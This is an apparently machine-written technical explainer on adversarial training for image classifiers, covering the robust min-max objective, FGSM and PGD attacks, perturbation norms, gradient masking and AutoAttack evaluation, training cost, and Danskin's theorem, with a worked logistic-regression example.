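# Adversarial training: worst-case steps on each example before the weight update, and the role of regularisers

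## What does it mean to train on the worst case of each example?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, less sensitive to small, deliberately harmful changes in their inputs. An image classifier with excellent test accuracy will often label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Before each update, adversarial training searches for a nearby version of the training example on which the model does badly, then trains the model on that version, either in place of the original or alongside it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers and often uses the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes).

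### Ordinary training

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, computes a score (a logit) for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities. For an image, $x$ is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the result fits the correct label $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

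Training lowers the average loss over the training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this by repeatedly drawing a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch, computing how the batch's average loss changes with each weight, and moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by working backwards through the network layer by layer. The same computation can also give the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which most attacks rely on.

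This procedure does not specify what the model should do on inputs very close to a training example. The average training loss can be low even if every image in the set has a point very close to it where the loss is very high.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that such points exist, and named them adversarial examples. They used an optimiser to search for a very small change that would make the network misclassify an image. On some datasets, including ImageNet, people could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye. The altered images also often fooled other networks with a different architecture or different training data. An adversarial example is an input changed within a stated limit to raise the model's loss. It keeps its original label, on the assumption that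 the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny changes to an input can matter so much, using only a linear score $w^\top x$. Suppose each of the $n$ input values moves by $\varepsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude $a$, the score rises by $\varepsilon a n$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.1 per pixel raises the score by $78.4a$. With random signs the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about $2.8a$ if the weights are of similar size.

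Harmful and random changes also have different effects when used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. After training on FGSM examples, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Two control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, so the noise gave almost no protection. The 17.9% makes the network look more robust than it is, though, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

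The limit on the change needs a unit. Write the change, or perturbation, as $\delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size that $\delta$ may have, and a norm defines size. Three are common:

- The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255, standard on CIFAR-10, lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, all at once.
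- The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of squared changes. It allows a large change to a few values or a small change to many.
- The sum of absolute values, $\|\delta\|_1$, puts a price on total change. To a first approximation the most damaging perturbation spends the whole budget on one value, or on very few.

A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by the maximum-norm budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. But that Euclidean budget allows a single value to change about sixteen times as much as the maximum-norm budget does. These norms are also only rough measures of whether two images look the same to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference that a viewer would care about,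 but it usually exceeds all of these budgets.

### The robust objective

With the budget fixed, the aim of adversarial training fits on one line:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Adversarial training chooses weights that make the robust loss small. The robust loss is the average, over the $N$ training examples, of the highest loss reachable by perturbing each example within the budget. The inner step is the search for the perturbation $\delta_i$ of each example $i$ with the weights fixed, and the outer step is the weight update with the perturbations fixed.

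The maximum is inside the sum, so each example has its own worst-case perturbation, and one that increases the loss on a picture of a cat need not affect the loss on a picture of a truck. If the maximum were outside the sum, with one $\delta$ shared by all the images, the problem would be to find the single pattern that most increases the total loss. That would be a weaker attack, since a sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum. Adversarial training also differs from minimising the loss on the hardest image in the dataset, because it averages the worst-case losses over all the examples. Since the perturbations do not interact, the search can treat each image in a minibatch separately, which is why the method fits easily into SGD.

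Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that if the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack can fool the network. A misclassified input has a probability of at most one half on its correct class, so its cross-entropy loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. An example whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 is therefore safe from every perturbation in the budget, including ones that nobody has thought of. In general, however, nobody can compute the worst-case loss of a deep network exactly. Searching for a high-loss perturbation gives only a lower bound, so in practice training minimises an underestimate of the robust loss.

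The min-max form is much older than neural networks. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging decisions by their worst outcome, and from the 1970s robust optimisation grew into a field that seeks solutions that remain good for every value of the data within an uncertainty set. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but their search was too slow to use extensively. FGSM made the search fast, and Goodfellow and colleagues described the result as minimising the worst-case error. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, then derived the procedure from robust optimisation, with a separate uncertainty set around each training example. Mądry and colleagues centred their study on this objective, traced its form back to Wald, and used projected gradient descent (PGD), a search in several small steps, for the inner maximum.

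### Penalising sensitivity instead

A regulariser is a term added to the training loss, or a constraint on the model, that favours some solutions over others. Weight decay, for example, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights, so that training prefers small weights among models that fit the data about equally well. Adversarial training computes a bad input and trains on it, whereas a regulariser can penalise the property that makes bad inputs possible, which is that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. The Lipschitz constant measures this property as the largest ratio of output change to input change. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) describes drawbacks of both approaches. Adversarial training needs a search at every training step, loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and offers no formal guarantee.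 A Lipschitz bound holds whatever the attack, but a function that gives the same output for every input has the smallest possible constant, and computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. The paper's method penalises violations of the bound at randomly sampled points, so the paper describes its robustness results as empirical, not certified. Adversarial training and regularisation are the same optimisation problem in some linear models, but the relation is looser in deep networks.

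### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack and perturbation budget. Robust accuracy can be zero even when clean accuracy is high. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network in the ordinary way on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing. The network reached a clean accuracy of 91.61%, but it classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly under a PGD attack with a maximum-norm budget of 0.1.

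A measured robust accuracy of zero is more trustworthy than a high one, because every misclassified input that an attack finds proves a vulnerability. If the attack finds none, there may be none to find, or the search may have been poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack gives a loose bound that makes the defence look good.

Gradient masking is a deceptive way for a search to fail, because adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that rescaling the logits can be enough to cause it. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit 2 higher than the wrong one, or a probability of about 88%. If all logits are multiplied by 100, every decision stays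 the same, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the gap is now 200, and the wrong class has a probability of around $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Each term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is weighted either by the probability of a wrong class or by how far the correct class's probability falls short of 1. These weights are now all zero, so an attack that follows the gradient stays where it started. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with nearly this defect. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left it with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while stronger attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

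Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search on a loss built from a ratio of logit differences, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again for nine wrong classes;
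- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

An input counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. Combining different attacks matters more than the strength of any one of them, because each fails badly on some model. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

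Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their set of attacks, on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation. The attacks disagreed most on a CIFAR-10 model that Pang and colleagues published in 2020. Its accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack, 31.4% in the original paper and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several newer defences that had been presented as the most robust yet scored lower. The most robust models in the comparison mostly used some variant of adversarial training. On MNIST, however,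 the most robust model came from a method that trains for provable guarantees. Its verified robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review combined with a testing tool, still describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". It cites, among other reasons, a finding that even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, shows gradient masking under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty strength.

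Many studies still use PGD alone. Durgule's protocol is fairly typical. It runs 20 steps from each of three random starting points per image and counts the worst result. He trained an ordinary network and two others on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss, each with a different budget.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
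| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Training with the smaller budget gave almost no protection at twice that budget, so a robust accuracy means very little unless its ε is reported. Durgule also warns against judging robustness by an attack's loss curves, because the two adversarially trained networks had similar curves but very different robust accuracy at ε = 0.2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he reports the curves at ε = 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differ by only about two points and similar curves are to be expected. He also tested one small architecture on one dataset without AutoAttack, so the non-zero figures in the table are upper bounds that a stronger test might well lower.

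## How is the adversarial example computed and used in the weight update?

The inner search and the weight update both fit inside the ordinary training loop. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the loop looks like this:

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a minibatch (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_B, y_B)

    for each image i in the minibatch:          # inner step, weights θ fixed
        δ_i ← random perturbation within the budget ε
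        repeat K times:
            g   ← gradient of L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i) with respect to the input
            δ_i ← δ_i + steepest step of size α, given g
            δ_i ← nearest perturbation within the budget ε
            δ_i ← clip so that x_i + δ_i lies between 0 and 1

    treat every δ_i as a constant               # outer step, perturbations fixed
    G ← average over i of the gradient of L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i)
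        with respect to the weights
    θ ← θ − η G
    discard every δ_i
```

$K$ is the number of ascent steps, $\alpha$ is the size of each step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate for the weight update. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) gives almost the same pseudocode for a single Euclidean step.

If the perturbations are treated as constants, the weight gradient leaves out how they depend on the weights. The next section discusses when this is legitimate. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so there is little choice with FGSM. They also tried perturbations that training can differentiate through, such as a scaled gradient, but these regularised the network much less.

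The program discards the perturbations because they exploit one particular set of weights. Mądry and colleagues computed adversarial examples against an ordinarily trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and tested the adversarially trained network on them. It classified 86.0% correctly, compared with 87.3% of clean images. When the same seven-step attack targeted the adversarially trained network directly, accuracy fell to 50.0%. Adversarial examples prepared once, before training, would therefore soon lose their effect as the weights changed.

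### The steepest step for each norm

The search gets its direction from the input gradient $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which has one entry per input value. For a small perturbation the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top \delta$$

The best perturbation under this approximation is the one that maximises $g^\top\delta$ within the budget, and it depends on the norm.

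- **Maximum norm.** Every coordinate can move by $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, and coordinate $i$ adds at most $\varepsilon|g_i|$. All of them reach that limit together at $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and the loss rises by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.
- **Euclidean norm.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^\top\delta \le \|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality when the two vectors point the same way. So $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, and the rise is about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.
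- **Sum of absolute values.** Each unit of budget spent on coordinate $i$ buys a rise of $|g_i|$, so the whole budget goes on the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$. The rise is about $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$.

In all three cases the rise is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the gradient's largest inner product with any vector of norm one.

The maximum-norm solution is FGSM, which is the loop above with $K=1$, $\alpha=\varepsilon$ and a start at $\delta=0$ instead of a random one. Shaham and colleagues derived all three steps this way. Their sum-of-absolute-values step made an MNIST network misclassify some digits by changing a single pixel.

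For a two-class linear model such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the true worst case, because the loss rises steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed by FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

### A worked example

For example, in logistic regression without a bias term, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the margin is $m = y\,w^\top x$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Let $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,1)$ and $y=+1$, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.5. The inputs are not pixels, so they need no clipping.

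The margin is $2-1=1$ and the loss is 0.313. The input gradient is $-\sigma(-m)\,y\,w$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Since $\sigma(-1)=0.269$, the gradient equals $(-0.538,\ 0.269)$. Its signs are minus and plus, so the perturbation is $(-0.5,\ +0.5)$ and the input becomes $(0.5,\ 1.5)$. The margin falls to $2(0.5)-1.5=-0.5$, so the model now misclassifies the example, and the loss rises to 0.974.

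The outer step uses the weight gradient $-\sigma(-m)\,y\,x$, computed at the perturbed input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two kinds of update compare as follows:

| | Ordinary step | Adversarial step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Margin | 1 | −0.5 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.974 |
| Weight gradient | (−0.269, −0.269) | (−0.311, −0.934) |
| New weights | (2.027, −0.973) | (2.031, −0.907) |
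| Worst-case loss with the new weights | 0.941 | 0.880 |

The ordinary step adds the same amount to both weights. The sum of their absolute values stays at 3, so an attacker can still reduce the margin by $0.5\times 3=1.5$. The adversarial step adds three times as much to the second weight as to the first, because the second input value is now three times the first. This lowers the sum of absolute values to 2.938.

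The adversarial step is also about 2.6 times as long as the ordinary step, because the loss is steeper at a misclassified input. Most of its advantage in this single update comes from the extra length. An ordinary step of the same length would have reduced the worst-case loss to 0.890.

The same $\varepsilon = 0.5$ raises the loss less in the other norms. In the Euclidean norm, the perturbation is $(-0.447,\ 0.224)$ and the loss is 0.754. In the sum-of-absolute-values norm, the perturbation is $(-0.5,\ 0)$, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693.

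### Several small steps

In a deep network the input gradient changes along the way, so the direction that looks best at the original image may be a poor one further out. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small move. For the maximum norm the update is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y)\right)$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which returns the allowed perturbation closest in Euclidean distance. The method climbs the loss, and its name contains "descent" only because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Strictly speaking, it isn't plain gradient ascent either. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, explain that gradients at the training examples are usually too small for efficient progress, so practitioners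 use the steepest step for the chosen norm, which has a fixed size $\alpha$.

The projection also depends on the norm. For the maximum norm, it clips each coordinate to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. For the Euclidean norm, it scales any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ down to length $\varepsilon$. For the sum of absolute values, if the sum exceeds $\varepsilon$, it moves every entry toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, $(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$ becomes $(0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0)$.

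The sum-of-absolute-values search needs two changes in practice. Moving one pixel at a time is slow, so Maini and colleagues spread each step over between 5 and 20 pixels, drawing the number at random. They also exclude pixels whose values are already at the edge of the valid range, because otherwise the search can keep choosing a pixel that can't be moved any further.

**Step size.** The steps together must be able to cross the allowed region. A search that starts at the original image needs to move only $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate to reach the boundary, but one that starts at a random point may need to move $2\varepsilon$. Goodwin and colleagues use $\alpha = 2.5\varepsilon/K$, so $K$ steps can cover $2.5\varepsilon$. Very large steps overshoot. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks using 20-step PGD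 with step sizes from $\varepsilon/8$ to $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon/4$ and $\varepsilon/2$ produced the most robust networks.

**Random start.** For the maximum norm, each coordinate of the starting perturbation is usually drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A robustness test may use several starts per image, but Mądry and colleagues used one per update in training, reasoning that each image gets a new start the next time it comes up.

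Some implementations draw the starting point from a Gaussian distribution instead. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared a well-known Gaussian-start implementation with a uniform-start one and found that their settings led to robust accuracies about five points apart. The two also differ in weight decay and in how they handle batch normalisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. Weight decay is the more likely cause, since a slight change in it alone could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points.

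**Clipping to valid inputs.** Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel of brightness 0.98 cannot rise by the usual 8/255, or about 0.031. The program therefore restricts each coordinate of $\delta$ to the range from $-x$ to $1-x$. That range always contains zero, so clipping can only shrink a perturbation, which keeps it within the size limit. Clipping matters most on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction.

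The loop trains against one norm at a time, and the protection carries over poorly to others. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against maximum-norm perturbations of 0.03 and tested it on 1,000 images. Its accuracy was about 50% under attacks of that kind but only 16.0% under sum-of-absolute-values attacks with a budget of 12. They then changed one line of the search so that each iteration tries the steepest step for each of three norms and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. The resulting network classified 47.0% of the images correctly against the worst of all the attacks in the three norms, compared with 40.6% when training averaged the losses from three separate searches.

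### Batch normalisation during the search

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In training mode, these statistics come from the current minibatch. In evaluation mode, which is how the finished network runs, the layers use fixed averages collected during training.

The inner step must run the network in either training or evaluation mode. In training mode, the loss on one image depends on every other image in the minibatch, so the searches are not quite independent. Evaluation mode makes them independent, but the search then uses a slightly different function from the one the weight update trains.

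In ordinary training, the difference between minibatch and stored statistics practically vanishes by the end. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that in adversarial training the means converge, but the minibatch variance still differs from the stored variance on some channels. The effect on results seems to be small. Pang and colleagues trained six CIFAR-10 architectures with adversarial examples crafted in either training or evaluation mode. Using evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on all six and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points, up for some networks and down for others.

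Batch normalisation also complicates the choice of what goes into a minibatch, because clean and adversarial images have different statistics. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an early attempt at adversarial training on ImageNet, recommends batch normalisation but reports that putting clean and adversarial images in the same minibatch was important. A later method, AdvProp, instead gives adversarial images their own batch-normalisation layers. According to *Easy Batch Normalization* (2022), this can improve accuracy on both clean and adversarial images.

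### Perturbed images alone, or a mixture

The loop above trains only on perturbed images, which is what the robust objective calls for. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the clean loss and the loss on the FGSM image:

$$\alpha_c\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha_c)\, L(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\ y)$$

They set $\alpha_c$ to 0.5, their first guess, and never tried another value. In the worked example, this mixture updates the weights to $(2.029,\ -0.940)$, halfway between the results of the other two updates.

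Their main interest was accuracy on clean examples, and the mixed loss improved it on MNIST. It lowered the test error of a network that already used dropout, a standard regulariser, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version of the network overfitted under ordinary training, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with the mixed loss.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* mixes clean and adversarial images, with one setting for the number of adversarial images in the minibatch and another for their weight in the loss. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) combines the clean loss and the loss on PGD examples in equal parts. It reports that this performs better than the pure min-max objective and that the clean term helps maintain accuracy on clean images. But a mixture no longer minimises the robust loss. It puts less emphasis on the worst case to improve clean accuracy, and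 the right balance depends on how often the model will be attacked.

### Results from 2015 and 2017

In 2015, Shaham and colleagues published the simplest form of the loop, which takes one ascent step from the original image and then makes one weight update on the perturbed images alone. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network's clean accuracy rose from 90.79% to 91.36% after retraining with the maximum-norm step, and the other two norms also brought small gains.

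Shaham and colleagues' evidence for robustness is much weaker. They collected 1,712 adversarial examples that had fooled the original network, and the retrained network classified 65.01% of them correctly. But Mądry and colleagues' result with borrowed examples shows that a network can do well on perturbations computed for other weights and still be easy to attack directly. Shaham and colleagues did attack the retrained network directly, but only with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that those results oddly include an accuracy of 70% at $\varepsilon=0.7$. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier should score that well, and the attack must have missed most of the errors it could have caused.

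In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD. For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and seven steps of size 2 from a random start. They trained a network ten times wider than a standard one, which reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. The adversarially trained version scored as follows:

| Attack on the network itself | Accuracy |
|---|---|
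| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Clean accuracy fell by eight points, whereas Shaham and colleagues had seen a small gain. But the model still classified nearly half of the test images correctly under an attack with almost three times as many steps as the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory", and later training methods have improved on it. On MNIST, with 40 steps and a budget of 0.3, their accuracy was much higher, at 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest attack.

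Network size mattered more than in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling it. The small versions could learn to classify clean digits accurately, but when trained on PGD examples they predicted the same class for every image. A constant prediction is perfectly robust, and it may be the best a network can do without the capacity for a more complicated boundary. As the networks grew, the loss on the adversarial examples fell.

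### What the search costs

Each ascent step takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the input gradient. The weight update takes one more of each. An update with $K$ ascent steps therefore takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one, or twice as much for FGSM and eight times as much for the seven-step search of Mądry and colleagues. Adding a clean term to the loss generally requires one more forward and one more backward pass. FGSM from the original image is an exception, because a single backward pass on the clean image can supply both the input gradient and the clean part of the weight gradient.

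Measured times are close to this count. Goodwin and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training set) on two graphics processors, with Euclidean perturbations. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours. One-step training took 2.9 hours, 2.3 times as long, and seven-step training took 9.1 hours, 7.4 times as long. The seven-step ratio is probably below eight because some of the work, such as loading data, does not grow with $K$. Computing the input gradient also takes slightly less computation than a full backward pass if the program skips the weight derivatives.

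"Free" adversarial training, which Goodwin and colleagues describe, reduces computation by taking both the input gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass. It reuses each minibatch several times so that the perturbation still gets several updates. Cutting $K$ to 1 saves the most computation. In Goodwin and colleagues' experiments, one-step training did slightly better than seven-step training against small perturbations and worse against large ones. One-step training can also fail suddenly and completely, for reasons discussed in a later section.

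### How accurately must the search solve its problem?

Mądry and colleagues argued that it hardly matters which maximum the search finds. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, yet their losses were closely clustered, with no extreme outliers. One random start should therefore do almost as well as many. In their MNIST results, though, going from one start to 20 reduced the trained network's accuracy under a 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%, so the choice of start decided the outcome for a few images in every hundred.

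Even when the losses cluster, the search may have missed the most damaging perturbations. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against perturbations limited by the sum of their absolute values. It kept 69.1% accuracy under the same type of PGD search used in training, but only 7.9% when they added other attacks with the same budget. The search had missed most of the damaging perturbations throughout training. Their network trained against maximum-norm perturbations had no such gap.

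Wang and colleagues proposed a way to measure, image by image, how close the search has come to a solution. They call it the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let $g$ now be the input gradient at the current perturbed image $x+\delta$. For the maximum norm,

$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} (\delta'-\delta)^\top g \;=\; \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \delta^\top g$$

This is the largest further rise in loss available within the budget, as estimated from the gradient at the current point. It is never negative, and it is zero when the gradient is zero or when every coordinate has already moved by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient. In the worked example, $c$ is $0.5\times 0.807 = 0.403$ at the original input and zero after the FGSM step, which confirms that one step solved the problem.

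The search computes $g$ anyway, so the criterion adds almost no computation. However, a low value is reassuring only if the gradients are informative, because a network whose gradients have vanished through gradient masking gets the best possible value, zero, even if the search has not moved at all.

Wang and colleagues also proved that if the search brings $c$ below some tolerance for every image, training approaches a point where the gradient of the robust loss is small, up to an error proportional to that tolerance. The proof assumes that the loss within each image's budget is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards like a dome with one peak. Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks with lower loss between them, so the theorem describes an easier problem than the one that arises with real networks.

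The experiments are a more useful guide. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues fixed the step size at $\varepsilon/6$ and varied the number of steps between 10 and 40, which hardly changed the final robustness. Twelve steps of that size can already cross the whole allowed region. Changing the step size made more difference, and settings with lower values of $c$ at the end of training produced more robust networks. The distribution of the loss on the adversarial examples was almost the same in every case, so one could not have told from the loss alone which search was better.

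More surprisingly, they found that a network trained with plain FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs and PGD after that was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They concluded that accurate adversarial examples matter late in training and can do harm early on. They therefore lowered the tolerance for $c$ gradually to zero during training and stopped the search on each image once it met the current tolerance. With the wide architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used, this method reached 48.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues. Under a stronger attack, which maximises a different loss, the gain was only about half a point (47.27% against 46.8%). Clean accuracy was about two points lower.

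Pang and colleagues later tested similar ideas under AutoAttack and did not find the same benefit. Raising $\varepsilon$ gradually from zero during the first 10 to 20 epochs made almost no difference. A related method, which stops the search early according to a different rule, raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to as much as 86.56% and lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD by less than a point. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to between 45.96% and 46.6%.

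## Is the gradient at the adversarial example the right one to follow?

The training loop treats the perturbation as a constant in the weight update, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. For a single example, training should reduce

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

If $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the perturbation that reaches this maximum, the chain rule gives

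$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) + \left(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The loop computes the weight gradient without the last term, which describes how the perturbation responds to new weights. This does no harm if the term is zero, as it usually is at a maximum. When $\delta^*$ lies strictly inside the budget, the input gradient must be zero, since otherwise a small move would raise the loss further. When $\delta^*$ lies on the surface of a Euclidean ball, the input gradient can be large, but it points straight out of the ball while $\delta^*$ can only move along the surface, so the product of the gradient and that movement is zero. Under the maximum norm, the perturbation often sits in a corner of the allowed box, where a tiny change in the weights does not move it.

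The function $g(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, with one weight $\theta$ and one input value $\delta$, shows the cancellation. The maximiser is $\delta=\theta$, so it changes at the same rate as the weight. The maximum is $\theta^2/2$, whose derivative is $\theta$. Differentiating $g$ with respect to $\theta$ while holding $\delta$ fixed gives $\delta$, which also equals $\theta$ at the maximiser.

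### Danskin's theorem

The chain-rule argument assumes that $\delta^*$ changes smoothly with the weights, which is often false. John Danskin's theorem of 1966 does without that assumption. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The theorem has three conditions:

- $S$ is non-empty and compact, which for images means closed and bounded. Every norm budget satisfies this.
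- $g$ is continuous, and for each $\delta$ in $S$ it is differentiable in $\theta$.
- The gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$ varies continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

Then $\varphi$ has a slope in every direction $h$, and

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all maximisers at $\theta$. If there is only one maximiser, $\varphi$ is differentiable and $\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$, which is exactly what the loop computes.

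Mądry and colleagues used this version to justify their training method. Some texts, including the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), give a version that also requires $g$ to be convex in the weights. Deep networks do not meet that condition, but the version above does not need it.

The proof for a unique maximiser traps the slope of $\varphi$ between two bounds. Move the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+th$, with $t$ small and positive. The old perturbation $\delta^*$ is still allowed, so $\varphi(\theta+th)\ge g(\theta+th,\delta^*)$, and therefore

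$$\frac{\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)}{t} \;\ge\; \frac{g(\theta+th,\delta^*)-g(\theta,\delta^*)}{t}$$

As $t$ shrinks, the right-hand side tends to $h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$.

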